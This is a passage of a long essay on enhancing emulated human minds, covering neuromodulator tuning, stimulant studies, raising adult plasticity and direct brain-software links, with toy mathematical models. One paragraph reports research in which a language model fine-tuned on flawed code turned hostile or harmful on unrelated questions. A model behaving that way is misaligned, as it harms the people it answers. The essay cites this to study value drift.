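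The limit is therefore mostly cognitive, and it would remain after the move to software. An engineer who wanted to raise it might begin by modestly increasing the prefrontal boost in copies, and only while they had a lot to remember. Besides measuring $K$, the engineer would need to test the altered copies with distractions, similar items, and problems that require combining what they remember. Four items have six pairs that a person could confuse or relate, and eight have 28. If scores on these tests fell as $K$ rose, it would be better to leave working memory as it was and give the emulation a notebook.

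## Tuning dopamine and noradrenaline

Changing how strongly neurons respond to dopamine or noradrenaline would need no extra chips, and some versions of the edit would alter only one number. There is more human evidence on this proposal than on most others, because millions of people take drugs that raise both chemicals. Most of the research concerns the prefrontal cortex, where studies usually find an inverted U, with performance best at a middle level of the chemical and worse with too little or too much.

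In 1979 Patricia Goldman and colleagues removed most of the dopamine from part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, which impaired working memory about as much as removing the tissue itself. Cools and Arnsten (2021) point out in *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* that the procedure removed noradrenaline too. Too much dopamine also does harm. Uncontrollable stress raises dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and impairs working memory, and a drug that blocks D1 receptors, the most common dopamine receptors there, reverses the impairment.

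*Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* describes an experiment that shows both sides of the curve in rats. The rats collected food from four arms of a maze and later had to visit the other four. Both blocking and stimulating D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex made the rats do worse.

### How D1 receptors produce the curve

In a standard test, a monkey sees a spot flash somewhere on a screen, waits several seconds, and then looks at where the spot was. Some prefrontal neurons, called delay cells, keep firing during the wait. Each has a preferred direction and fires most when the monkey is remembering a spot in that direction.

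*Relationship Between Neuromodulation and Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* summarises two experiments on these cells. In 1995 Graham Williams and Patricia Goldman-Rakic applied a drug that blocks D1 receptors. A low dose made the cells fire more for their preferred direction and slightly less for others, while a high dose nearly silenced them. In 2007 Susheel Vijayraghavan and colleagues stimulated the receptors instead. Weak stimulation reduced firing for directions other than the preferred one, which made the memory more precise, and strong stimulation reduced firing for every direction.

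In the two experiments, a small change in either direction sharpened the cells' responses. At the top of a single smooth curve, a small change either way would have made them slightly worse, so presumably the cells or the monkeys started from different levels in each experiment.

Cools and Arnsten explain the curve by two effects of a molecule called cAMP, which a cell makes more of when dopamine binds to its D1 receptors. A moderate amount probably helps keep NMDA receptors in place at the synapse, which strengthens the connections through which delay cells keep one another firing. Some of the evidence for this step comes from rodents. A larger amount opens potassium channels near the synapse, and positive charge leaks out through them, which weakens incoming signals. The weaker signals, which come from cells tuned to other directions, fade first, so a modest increase makes the memory more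 precise. If still more channels open, the cell also loses the signal it was holding. When experimenters blocked one type of these channels, strong D1 stimulation no longer silenced the cells.

An engineer could do the same in an emulation by making the potassium channels insensitive to cAMP. But those channels also block irrelevant signals, so the edit might produce strong, vague memories. The decline at high levels is therefore a cognitive trade-off, and it would remain in software. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* describes a model of monkey cortex in which sustained activity rises and then falls as simulated dopamine increases, in both frontal and parietal regions. *A large-scale neural network model of the influence of neuromodulatory levels* sets dopamine and noradrenaline separately and finds an inverted U for each. The modellers were trying to match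 the animal experiments, so their results show that software can have the same limit as a brain but add little evidence about brains.

Most of the early D1 drugs also bind to the receptor much more tightly than dopamine does, so their effects resemble the state of a stressed brain more than a calm one. Experimenters have only recently used weaker-binding drugs and seen directly that D1 stimulation can excite delay cells.

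### Noradrenaline and its competing receptors

Noradrenaline's inverted U arises mainly from two receptors with opposite effects. The α2A receptor binds noradrenaline tightly, so moderate amounts activate it. Once active, the receptor reduces cAMP, closes potassium channels and strengthens connections between delay cells. The α1 receptor binds less tightly and becomes active mostly under stress, when it weakens those connections.

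A receptor that binds a chemical with constant $K$ is occupied a fraction $c/(c+K)$ of the time at concentration $c$. If $K$ is 1 for α2A and 10 for α1 (invented values), and the two effects are equally strong, the net benefit is

$$\frac{c}{c+1} - \frac{c}{c+10}$$

| Noradrenaline, $c$ | α2A effect | α1 effect | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
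| 30 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Without α1 receptors, the benefit would keep rising towards 1 and there would be no inverted U. Evolution was limited to one chemical acting on both receptors, but an engineer could switch off the α1 receptors.

Drugs can already do some of this tuning. Guanfacine, which stimulates α2A receptors, improves working memory in monkeys and helps people with attention disorders. Cools and Arnsten say it can also help healthy people, but Ulrich Müller and colleagues (2005) tested 60 healthy men and found no improvement. Stimulating α2A receptors further may help little if a healthy, calm person already gets most of the benefit.

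The α1 receptors may also be useful. Cools and Arnsten suggest that brief bursts of α1 activity loosen existing connections so the network can reorganise after something unexpected. An emulation without α1 receptors might concentrate very well but keep following a plan that no longer made sense.

Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen made a related argument in 2005. Noradrenaline reaches the cortex from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, and they proposed that it changes the gain of neurons, meaning how sharply output depends on input. A common formula for a neuron's output is

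$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-gx}}$$

where $x$ is the input and $g$ the gain. With $g = 1$, inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. With $g = 3$, they give 0.95 and 0.05. When the locus coeruleus fires in short bursts after relevant events, the gain rises just as the brain needs to respond to them. When it fires fast all the time, irrelevant events get the same boost and the animal becomes distractible. Aston-Jones and Cohen argued that this is useful if the current task no longer pays and the animal should look for something better. What a laboratory scores as a failure of attention may be a sensible search.

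### Where a person starts

If performance follows an inverted U, the same dose of a dopamine-raising drug should help someone who has too little dopamine and harm someone who already has enough. Researchers have tested this with the gene for COMT, an enzyme that clears dopamine from the frontal cortex. The gene has two common versions, val and met. Val makes a more active enzyme, so people with two val copies should have less prefrontal dopamine than people with two met copies.

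Mattay, Goldberg and colleagues (2003), in *Catechol O-methyltransferase val158-met genotype and individual variation in the brain response*, gave volunteers amphetamine, which raises dopamine. Those with two val copies improved, while those with two met copies were unaffected on easier memory tasks and got worse on the hardest. The inverted U predicts this pattern, and many papers cite the study, but the first group had only ten people and the second had six.

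Wardle, Hart and colleagues (2012), in *Does COMT genotype influence the effects of d-amphetamine on executive functioning?*, tried to replicate the result with about 200 people. On similar tests, they found no effect of amphetamine and no difference between the genotypes. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Catechol-O-methyltransferase val158met genotype modulates sustained attention*, Hamidovic, Dlugos and colleagues (2010) gave amphetamine to 161 volunteers and found half of the predicted pattern. On the drug, people with at least one val copy matched symbols to numbers faster and had fewer lapses of attention. The 53 people with two met copies got neither better nor worse at matching symbols. Their lapses of attention did not change either, possibly because they already had the fewest in the study and so had little room to improve.

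The best support for the falling side of the curve comes from an experiment without drugs. Zareyan (2020) put 140 people under very mild social stress, which should raise prefrontal dopamine slightly. People with two val copies did better on a self-control test when stressed, while people with a met copy did better when calm. This result also needs replication, since two earlier teams had found only the harm from stress.

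The link between the COMT gene and dopamine is uncertain. Brain scans that estimate dopamine from its receptors have given inconsistent results, and *Cortical Dopamine Transmission as Measured with the [11C]FLB 457* found that COMT genotype did not influence dopamine transmission in the cortex.

Other researchers use working memory capacity to estimate a person's starting dopamine level. Roshan Cools and Mark D'Esposito reviewed this work in 2011. Bromocriptine, a drug that stimulates a different dopamine receptor, D2, tends to help people with a small capacity and harm people with a large one. Two small brain-scan studies had suggested that people with a small capacity make less dopamine, but in 2023 Ruben van den Bosch, Cools and colleagues scanned 94 people and found evidence against the link. Capacity may still predict who benefits from a drug, perhaps for some other reason.

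Chance can also produce what looks like an inverted U. Suppose that scores on two days correlate at 0.7. Someone who scores 10 points below average on the placebo day will on average score 7 below on another day, so a useless drug appears to add 3 points, and to take 3 points from someone who scored 10 above. Many of the bromocriptine studies avoided this by measuring the starting level with a separate test.

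### Stimulants in healthy people

Most people who take stimulants to think better do not know their starting level, and on average they gain little. In an early meta-analysis of methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), Dimitris Repantis and colleagues found some effect on memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function, according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled a larger set of trials and found average gains of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate, 0.12 for modafinil (a drug that keeps people awake), and none for amphetamine. On an IQ scale, those gains would be about 3 and 2 points, though most trials tested single abilities such as recall.

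The benefit to learning appears mainly when people have to remember material later. *The impact of neuroscience on society* takes this as a sign that the drugs help to store memories. Easy tests may also hide some gains. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug made people feel better but did not improve performance at any dose, and many of them reached the top score on the attention tests.

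Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave forty volunteers a harder problem. They had to choose items of different weights and values to make a knapsack as valuable as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each person did this on four days, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), modafinil or a placebo. People found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, but they slightly lowered the average value of the knapsacks.

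They worked harder for this result. On methylphenidate, they spent 29 seconds longer on each problem and made about six more moves (putting an item in or taking one out). Dextroamphetamine had similar effects, and the increases on modafinil were too small to be significant. The value gained per move fell with all three drugs.

That last measure falls automatically when people make extra moves for the same result. Someone who reaches 90% of the best value gains 6 points per move if it takes 15 moves and 4.3 if it takes 21. The first full knapsack people put together on the drugs also had fewer items in common with the best one, which is better evidence that the thinking itself got worse. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the volunteers were more motivated but less systematic.

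They also report that people who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs. This reversal is surprising, because a drug that made everyone equally erratic would shrink the differences between people without reversing them. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. The experiment had only 40 volunteers, so the reversal needs confirmation. It also tested a single dose of each drug, at the high end of the normal range, so it cannot show whether a lower dose would have worked better.

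### Two tasks and one setting

Even someone who knew their own curve would have to choose which task to tune for. Cools and Arnsten suggest that broad, loosely focused activity may suit creative work and that narrower activity may suit mathematics. In people, methylphenidate makes the contents of working memory steadier but harder to update. In 2006 Stan Floresco and colleagues found that extra D1 stimulation, which harms working memory in rats, did not affect the animals' ability to switch to a new rule.

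Suppose that scores on two tasks depend on a dopamine setting $d$ as follows:

$$A = 1 - (d-0.4)^2 \qquad B = 1 - (d-0.6)^2$$

| Setting | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6 gains 0.01 on one task and loses 0.03 on the other. Switching perfectly between the two settings gains 0.01 on each, a difference that few experiments could detect.

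There is far more to gain from a poor starting point. At $d = 0.2$, the average is 0.90. Moving to a fixed $d = 0.5$ raises it by 0.09, and perfect switching adds only another 0.01.

Switching is worth more when the best settings are further apart. If they differ by $D$ and the person spends equal time on each task, switching beats the best fixed setting by

$$\frac{D^2}{4}$$

If the best settings are 0.1 and 0.9, $D$ is 0.8 and the gain is 0.16, sixteen times as much as before. Nobody knows how far apart the best settings are for real tasks.

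The switching also has to be accurate. Using the wrong task's setting gives a loss of $D^2$, four times the loss from staying in the middle. A controller that chooses wrongly more than a quarter of the time is therefore worse than no controller, whatever $D$ is. An engineer's controller would also have to improve on the switching that a living brain already does to some extent. Noradrenaline and dopamine rise and fall with events, and the prefrontal cortex sends signals back to the cells that release them.

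### What software could tune

A pill such as methylphenidate spreads through the whole brain and lasts for hours. It raises dopamine and noradrenaline together, and both then act on every receptor they can reach. In an emulation, an engineer could make D1 receptors more responsive in one patch of prefrontal cortex for the two seconds someone holds a number in mind, then restore them. Early D1 drugs affected blood pressure badly enough to hold back research in people, but this adjustment would not involve the heart or blood vessels.

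Copies would also solve the problem of the unknown starting level. An engineer could run the same person on the same task at a dozen settings and plot that person's own curve, rather than guess from a gene or a memory test.

One promising use would be to stop the prefrontal cortex from failing under stress. A good explanation for why we did not evolve this way is that switching to fast, habitual responses may save an animal from a predator. An emulation sitting an exam does not face that danger and needs its working memory. The engineer could weaken α1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex only when stress was high, so that the network could still reorganise at other times. As in the two-task example, most of the gain would come from correcting bad moments, so someone who was already calm and alert would notice little.

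All of this requires an emulation that includes the receptors and their effects. One that represented dopamine as a single number for the whole brain would allow no better targeting than a pill. The emulation might also undo a lasting edit, for instance by releasing less dopamine after the edit made receptors more sensitive.

### Changing what a person wants

Dopamine also carries information about reward. In the standard theory, dopamine rises in bursts after good surprises and dips after bad ones, and the brain uses these changes to correct its expectations. If an edit strengthens the bursts but not the dips, the expectations become wrong.

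Take a gamble that pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, so that it is worth 0.5. Let good surprises count $k$ times as much as bad ones. The expected value $V$ stops changing when the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$k(1-V) = V \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$ the person learns the true value of 0.5. With $k = 2$ they learn 0.67, and would happily pay 0.6 for each gamble and lose money. They might still do perfectly well on a working memory test. (An edit could also change how fast people learn, which is a question about plasticity.)

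Drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors can change what people want. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease and found that 17% of those taking these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, buying or eating, compared with 7% of those who were not. These people were ill, and their drugs act mostly on D2 and D3 receptors, so the figures do not carry over to a small change in D1.

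Stimulants also change how much effort a reward seems worth. Mice given amphetamine or methylphenidate more often chose to work for a reward instead of settling for ordinary food (*Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task*). The knapsack volunteers may have persisted for a similar reason. Besides memory, the COMT gene also influences how the brain responds to reward, as Dreher, Kohn and colleagues (2008) found (*Variation in dopamine genes influences responsivity of the human reward system*). Martens, Dalton and colleagues (2022) report no effect on emotional processing, however (*Catechol-O-methyltransferase activity does not influence emotional processing in men*).

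Precise edits should reduce the problem. In monkeys, the dopamine cells that supply the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where delay cells are, seem to respond to anything important, good or bad. Other dopamine cells respond specifically to reward. An engineer could therefore alter D1 receptors in that region and leave the reward signals elsewhere untouched. But the prefrontal cortex also influences when dopamine cells fire, and its representation of the current task affects which events count as surprising. A change that at first improved concentration could still gradually alter what the person found rewarding.

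An engineer would therefore need to let altered and unaltered copies choose how to spend their time over months, and compare their choices. Asking the altered copies whether they liked the change would not be enough, because the edit may have affected their answer.

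## Raising adult plasticity

Adults find some things much harder to learn than children do. A 40-year-old immigrant can learn a new language well but usually keeps an accent, while a five-year-old usually doesn't. An engineer might try to give an emulated adult a child's ability to learn by making its synapses change more readily. But the same change may also make it easier to overwrite what the person already knows, likes and cares about.

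### Critical periods and what closes them

A critical period is a time, usually early in life, when experience changes the brain unusually easily and lastingly. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of each kitten closed for some weeks. Afterwards, the visual cortex hardly responded to that eye, even though the eye was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

Inhibitory neurons play a large part in ending these periods. *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action* describes how a fast-firing type that contains the protein parvalbumin matures towards the end of a period and increases inhibition. But inhibition also helps start the period. In 2000 Michela Fagiolini and Takao Hensch found that a drug that strengthens inhibition could open the visual critical period early in mice. An engineer therefore can't assume that reducing inhibition will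 always increase plasticity.

Molecular brakes then keep the circuits stable. Perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar, form around many parvalbumin neurons. The Nogo receptor responds to the insulation on nerve fibres and limits new growth. Lynx1, a small protein, makes some receptors less sensitive to acetylcholine, a neuromodulator involved in attention. According to *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity*, when these brakes are lifted in adult rodents, closing one eye can again reshape the visual cortex.

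The evolutionary optimality challenge is hard to answer here because a single mutation can disable Lynx1, so evolution could easily have produced adults without that brake. Julie Miwa and colleagues reported in 2006 that mice without Lynx1 learned to associate a signal with a shock better than normal mice, but their neurons degenerated as they aged. In 2013 Jan-Harry Cabungcal and colleagues found that perineuronal nets, another brake on plasticity, protect parvalbumin neurons from chemical damage. An emulation would escape this physical damage. But if the brakes also protect memories, removing them would harm an emulation's memory too.

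### Valproate and absolute pitch

Absolute pitch is the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Nearly everyone who has it began musical training in early childhood. In *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013) tested whether the epilepsy drug valproate could help adults learn it. Valproate also blocks enzymes that help keep genes switched off, and blocking those enzymes had restored some early plasticity in adult mice.

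Twenty-four young men took valproate or a placebo for two weeks. In the second week they watched a ten-minute video each day that paired six notes with names such as Sarah and David. They then tried to name 18 piano tones. Guessing would produce three correct answers on average. The 11 men on valproate averaged 5.09 correct, and the 12 on placebo averaged 3.50 (one man's data were lost to a computer fault).

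The difference was statistically significant, but the gain was small. A man who knew one of the six notes perfectly and guessed the rest from the other five names would have scored about 6. After a break, 18 of the men swapped treatments and studied six new notes. This time the valproate group averaged 2.75 and the placebo group 3.33, neither better than guessing.

Gervain and colleagues suggest that the names from the first round interfered with the second, a possibility they had anticipated. The first result could also have been luck. Of the 18 men who took both treatments, 17 correctly guessed which was which, mostly from drowsiness and nausea, though they did not know what the experimenters expected to find. Nobody checked whether the learning lasted.

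Adults may not need a drug to learn absolute pitch. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* points out that the learning in the valproate trial fell well short of absolute pitch, and tests intensive training instead. In *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) trained 12 adults for eight weeks. Two of them learned to name all 12 notes quickly and accurately, so the childhood window for learning absolute pitch evidently doesn't close completely.

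Another drug, the antidepressant fluoxetine, restored plasticity in the visual cortex of adult rats in 2008. In 2018, Henri Huttunen and colleagues gave it to adults with a lazy eye who were also doing visual training, but it added nothing to the training's effect.

### Psychedelics and social learning in mice

*Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which each mouse spent a day with its cage mates on one kind of bedding and a day alone on another. Young mice come to prefer the bedding they associate with company. Adult males normally don't, but they did if they had received a psychedelic two days earlier.

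Psilocybin, LSD, ketamine and ibogaine all reopened the period, as MDMA had in an earlier experiment, but for different lengths of time. A week after ketamine, the mice no longer learned the preference. The period stayed open for two weeks after psilocybin or MDMA, three weeks after LSD, and at least four weeks after ibogaine. Drugs whose immediate effects last longer in people kept the period open longer in mice.

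These drugs altered the conditions under which synapses can change, an effect Nardou and colleagues call metaplasticity, rather than making every synapse more changeable. In the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, signals between neurons were about as strong and frequent after treatment as before. But when the experimenters added oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, to slices of tissue, it weakened signalling, as it does in young animals. Learning about cocaine was no stronger than before. Multiplying every learning rate in an emulation would be a much cruder change.

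Experience while the period is open also matters. *Current perspectives on psychedelic treatments in Europe* reports that MDMA reopened the period in mice that were with other mice but not in isolated ones. The learning can also be unpleasant. In *Acute psilocybin or ethocybin leads to a sustained increase*, male mice received psilocybin a day after learning to associate a tone with a shock. Three days later they froze for longer than untreated mice, a sign that they remembered the danger more strongly.

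Nardou's team tested whether adult mice could learn something new. They did not test whether the mice lost any earlier learning, which someone considering the same change would most want to know.

### Removing the nets

When an adult mouse has learned to fear a tone, playing the tone repeatedly without a shock reduces the fear, but the fear tends to return later. In very young mice it doesn't return. Nadine Gogolla and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the perineuronal nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and report in *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (2009) that fear reduced this way then didn't return in adult mice either.

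*Perineuronal Nets in the CNS* notes that the enzyme worked if the mice received it before they learned the fear, but had no effect if they received it after learning the fear and before the experimenters tried to remove it. Removing the nets therefore made new memories erasable but left the existing one protected, which is mildly reassuring about the safety of old memories.

Poli, Viglione and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1*, got a similar result in mice that lacked a protein that holds the nets together. These mice learned normally to fear a tone that predicted shocks, and they still feared it nine days later if nobody tried to remove the fear. But they lost the fear faster than normal mice once the tone stopped predicting shocks, and they still showed less of it 42 days later. Weaker nets made it easier for new experience to undo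 a memory, without making the mice generally forgetful over at least nine days.

Results from other regions are less reassuring. *The extracellular matrix and perineuronal nets in memory* (Fawcett, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) collects the findings used in the table.

| Where experimenters weakened the nets | Effect |
|---|---|
| Perirhinal cortex | Better memory for familiar objects |
| Deep cerebellar nuclei | Faster learning of a blink, slightly worse retention |
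| Auditory cortex | Easier relearning of sounds, weaker expression of fear |
| Entorhinal cortex | Unstable internal map of space |
| Secondary visual cortex, weeks after learning | Failure to recall an old fear |

The cerebellar result shows the tradeoff most clearly. Mice learn to blink at a signal that comes before a puff of air. *Cerebellar plasticity and associative memories are controlled by perineuronal nets* (2020) reports that the nets thin out during this learning and return once the mice have mastered it, so the brain apparently already loosens this limit on plasticity during learning and restores it afterwards. Dissolving the nets helped the mice learn, but the mice needed intact nets to retain the memory. Another experiment found that the same treatment worsened learning. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that differences in species or method may explain the discrepancy.

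The visual cortex result is the most worrying, since the animals had learned the fear weeks before they lost their nets. It conflicts with the idea that removing nets endangers only new memories. Either the effect of removing nets differs between brain regions, or old memories come to depend on the nets in a way that recent ones don't.

### How long a memory lasts

Stefano Fusi and Larry Abbott analysed the tradeoff mathematically in 2007. Their simplest case extends the toy model described earlier, in which each new memory resets a random fraction $q$ of the synapses. In a network of $N$ synapses, about $Nqe^{-qt}$ still carry a memory after $t$ further ones. All the other memories add random noise, and random contributions from $N$ synapses add up to only about $\sqrt{N}$. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the memory compared with the noise:

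$$q\sqrt{N}\,e^{-qt}$$

The memory becomes unreadable when this ratio falls to about 1, which happens after

$$t = \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{q}$$

further memories. For a network with 100 million synapses, $\sqrt{N}$ is 10,000.

| Fraction reset, $q$ | Starting strength | Further memories before it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2,300 |
| 0.00027 | 2.7 | 3,700 |

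Raising $q$ from 0.01 to 0.1 shortens a memory's lifetime by 85%. The last row shows the longest lifetime possible in this model, but those memories are barely readable from the start.

Adding synapses barely extends how long memories last, because $N$ appears only inside the logarithm. When $q$ is 0.01, a network with ten thousand times as many synapses keeps a memory only twice as long. Adding cortex first would therefore do little to make raising plasticity safer.

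Real brains can't work quite like this model. A person who stored one memory a minute would store 460 in less than eight hours, and so would forget breakfast by bedtime. Brains use only a small share of their synapses for each memory, rehearse some memories, and probably have more complicated synapses than the model does.

### Synapses with several timescales

Mixing fast and slow synapses greatly reduces the tradeoff, because the mixed network has most of the strength of a fast network and most of the endurance of a slow one. If half of the 100 million synapses have a $q$ of 0.1 and the other half have a $q$ of 0.001, a new memory starts with a strength of about 707 in the fast half, and the slow half can still recall it after about 1,960 further memories.

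An engineer could then raise plasticity by increasing either the fast rate or the slow rate. Doubling the fast rate doubles a memory's starting strength, and a memory in the slow half still lasts for 1,960 further memories. Raising the slow rate tenfold, to 0.01, cuts that lifetime to about 430. Doubling the fast rate is safer, but it shortens a memory's lifetime in the fast half from 66 further memories to 36, so some events might fade before the hippocampus could replay them to the cortex.

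A single synapse can also change on several timescales. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Fusi modelled one as a row of beakers joined by narrow tubes. Each experience adds liquid to the first beaker or removes some, and the levels in the later ones change slowly. In their model a memory fades roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, much more slowly than $e^{-qt}$, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to $N$. Nobody knows how closely human synapses resemble this model. If the resemblance is close, plasticity involves many rates, and an emulation that stored only one number per synapse would leave most of them out.

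### Values and personality

A person might mind losing their honesty or their love for their family more than losing an old memory. No study has measured whether raised plasticity alone makes people lose their values, so predictions about this are inferences.

The formula suggests one way this could happen, if a value is something the brain learns and then strengthens each time the person acts on it. At $q = 0.01$, a value used once every 100 memories falls from a strength of 100 to 37 between uses, and survives. At $q = 0.1$, it falls from 1,000 to 0.05 and is gone before its next use. Values used daily would survive, but loyalty to a friend seen twice a year might not. The person's surroundings would also matter more, because they determine which values get used. Some motives, such as hunger and the wish for company, probably depend less on learned connections and would be safer.

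Adult personality is fairly stable, although it changes. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies in 2000 that tested the same people twice, about seven years apart on average. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at around age 30, and 0.74 between 50 and 70. Falling plasticity could explain the rise, but so could adults settling into steady jobs and marriages and choosing surroundings that suit them. Raising an emulation's plasticity might therefore change its personality little if its life stayed the same.

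Psychedelics offer a rough test of raising adult plasticity, if they raise it in people as they seem to in mice. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that openness, a personality trait that includes imagination and curiosity, rose after a high dose of psilocybin. In volunteers who had a mystical experience, it was still above its original level more than a year later. The other four main personality traits did not change.

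Other trials found smaller effects. In the 1960s William McGlothlin and colleagues gave 24 volunteers three strong doses of LSD. Six months later many said they appreciated music and art more, but their scores on tests of personality, attitudes and values differed little from those of volunteers who had taken amphetamine or a weak dose of LSD. Brandon Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined a trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, in people with depression. Personality improved somewhat in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Therapy can also change personality without a psychedelic. Roberts and colleagues pooled treatment studies in 2017 and found that personality scores changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks.

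These results are evidence against the fear that a few weeks of raised plasticity destroys a person's identity, but we can infer little from them about a larger or longer increase. The drugs also cause intense experiences, and volunteers often get support from therapists, so nobody can tell how much of any change came from plasticity.

### Forgetting in artificial networks

Artificial networks are a useful comparison because an engineer can set their learning rate directly, although most of them learn by methods that brains don't seem to use. McCloskey and Cohen's small network had nothing to protect its earlier learning, and it forgot one set of sums while learning another. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind greatly reduced this kind of forgetting by estimating how much each connection mattered to earlier tasks and making the important ones harder to change. An engineer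 could do the same for an emulation only with tests that revealed which synapses mattered, and such tests are much harder to imagine for kindness than for arithmetic.

Artificial neural networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy reached 89% on early tasks but had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a far simpler network. Some units had stopped responding to anything, and many connection weights had grown very large. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals kept the networks learning.

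An emulation that ran for centuries might lose plasticity in a similar way, and raising its learning rate would not necessarily restore it. Adding new neurons might, but in Akers's experiments on mice, new neurons in the hippocampus caused forgetting.

In later work on language models, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that models learning a new skill forgot less when they learned by reinforcement from their own attempts than when they copied supplied examples. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. If brains are similar, an emulation that practised a skill in its own way would forget less than one that learned to imitate somebody else.

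Narrow training can also change something that looks like values. Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The result may not carry over to emulations, because a language model's behavior toward people is shaped late in training and from text, while a person's values form over a lifetime of experience. It is still a reason to test an emulation's values after learning that seems unrelated to them.

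### Raising plasticity in an emulation

As with dopamine, an engineer could limit extra plasticity to one region of the brain. Someone who wanted to learn to distinguish the tones of Mandarin could have more changeable synapses in the auditory cortex and ordinary ones in the regions that matter most for planning and attachment. This would still affect other regions, because once the auditory cortex represents sounds differently, every region that receives its signals has to adjust.

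Keeping the period of raised plasticity short limits the damage to existing memories. In the simple model, a memory just stored at $q = 0.01$ has a strength of 100 and would become unreadable after 460 new memories if $q$ stayed the same. If the engineer then raises $q$ to 0.1, its strength falls to 14 after 20 new memories, and it becomes unreadable after 46. The brain thins its perineuronal nets during learning and rebuilds them afterwards, which looks like a sensible pattern to copy.

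If the result is bad, the engineer can restore a saved state, but this also erases the new skill. Copying only the changed synapses of the auditory cortex into the saved brain might preserve the skill, but only if the rest of the brain had not adjusted to them. Nobody has tried this, even in an animal model.

All these options assume that the emulation's ordinary update rules are right. People can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still talk and reason, so the brain tolerates some errors in its wiring. It seems less tolerant of changes to the chemistry of learning. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, may hold a normal conversation and remember none of it the next day. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise seem normal in an interview but, over months, develop moods and habits that the original person would not have developed.

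How much a small error matters depends on whether the rules correct themselves. Suppose that synapses switch between weak and strong, equally often in each direction, so that half of them are strong. If the emulation strengthens synapses 10% too often, the share of strong ones settles at

$$\frac{1.1}{1.1 + 1} \approx 52\%$$

and goes no further. But if an error makes some synapses grow by 0.1% a day and nothing opposes it, they are 38 times too strong after ten years. Raising plasticity would bring that growth on sooner, since at ten times the rate it takes one year.

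## Connecting an emulated mind directly to software and external memory

An emulated person could use software without any change to the brain. The computer running the emulation would send the image of a simulated screen to the simulated eyes and register what the simulated fingers typed. The person could then use a calculator, a search engine or a library of notes much as an office worker does. A direct connection would pass information straight between software and neurons, and would be worth its risks only if it worked better than the simulated screen.

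Ordinary equipment sets a fairly high standard for a direct link. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that pointing with a mouse conveys about 5 to 6 bits a second, while Brainfingers, a headband that picks up electrical signals from the forehead, conveys 0.3 to 0.5. A link to an emulation would not have to detect weak signals through skin, so it could carry far more than either, though it is less clear how much of that capacity a person could use.

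### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit. The senses take in about a billion bits a second.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason. In blindfolded cube solving, competitors first study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. There are about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in information at

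$$\frac{65}{5.5} \approx 12 \text{ bits per second}$$

and then spent about seven seconds moving the pieces. If hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have been much faster than solving it. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a high-capacity brain implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and could just as well use a telephone.

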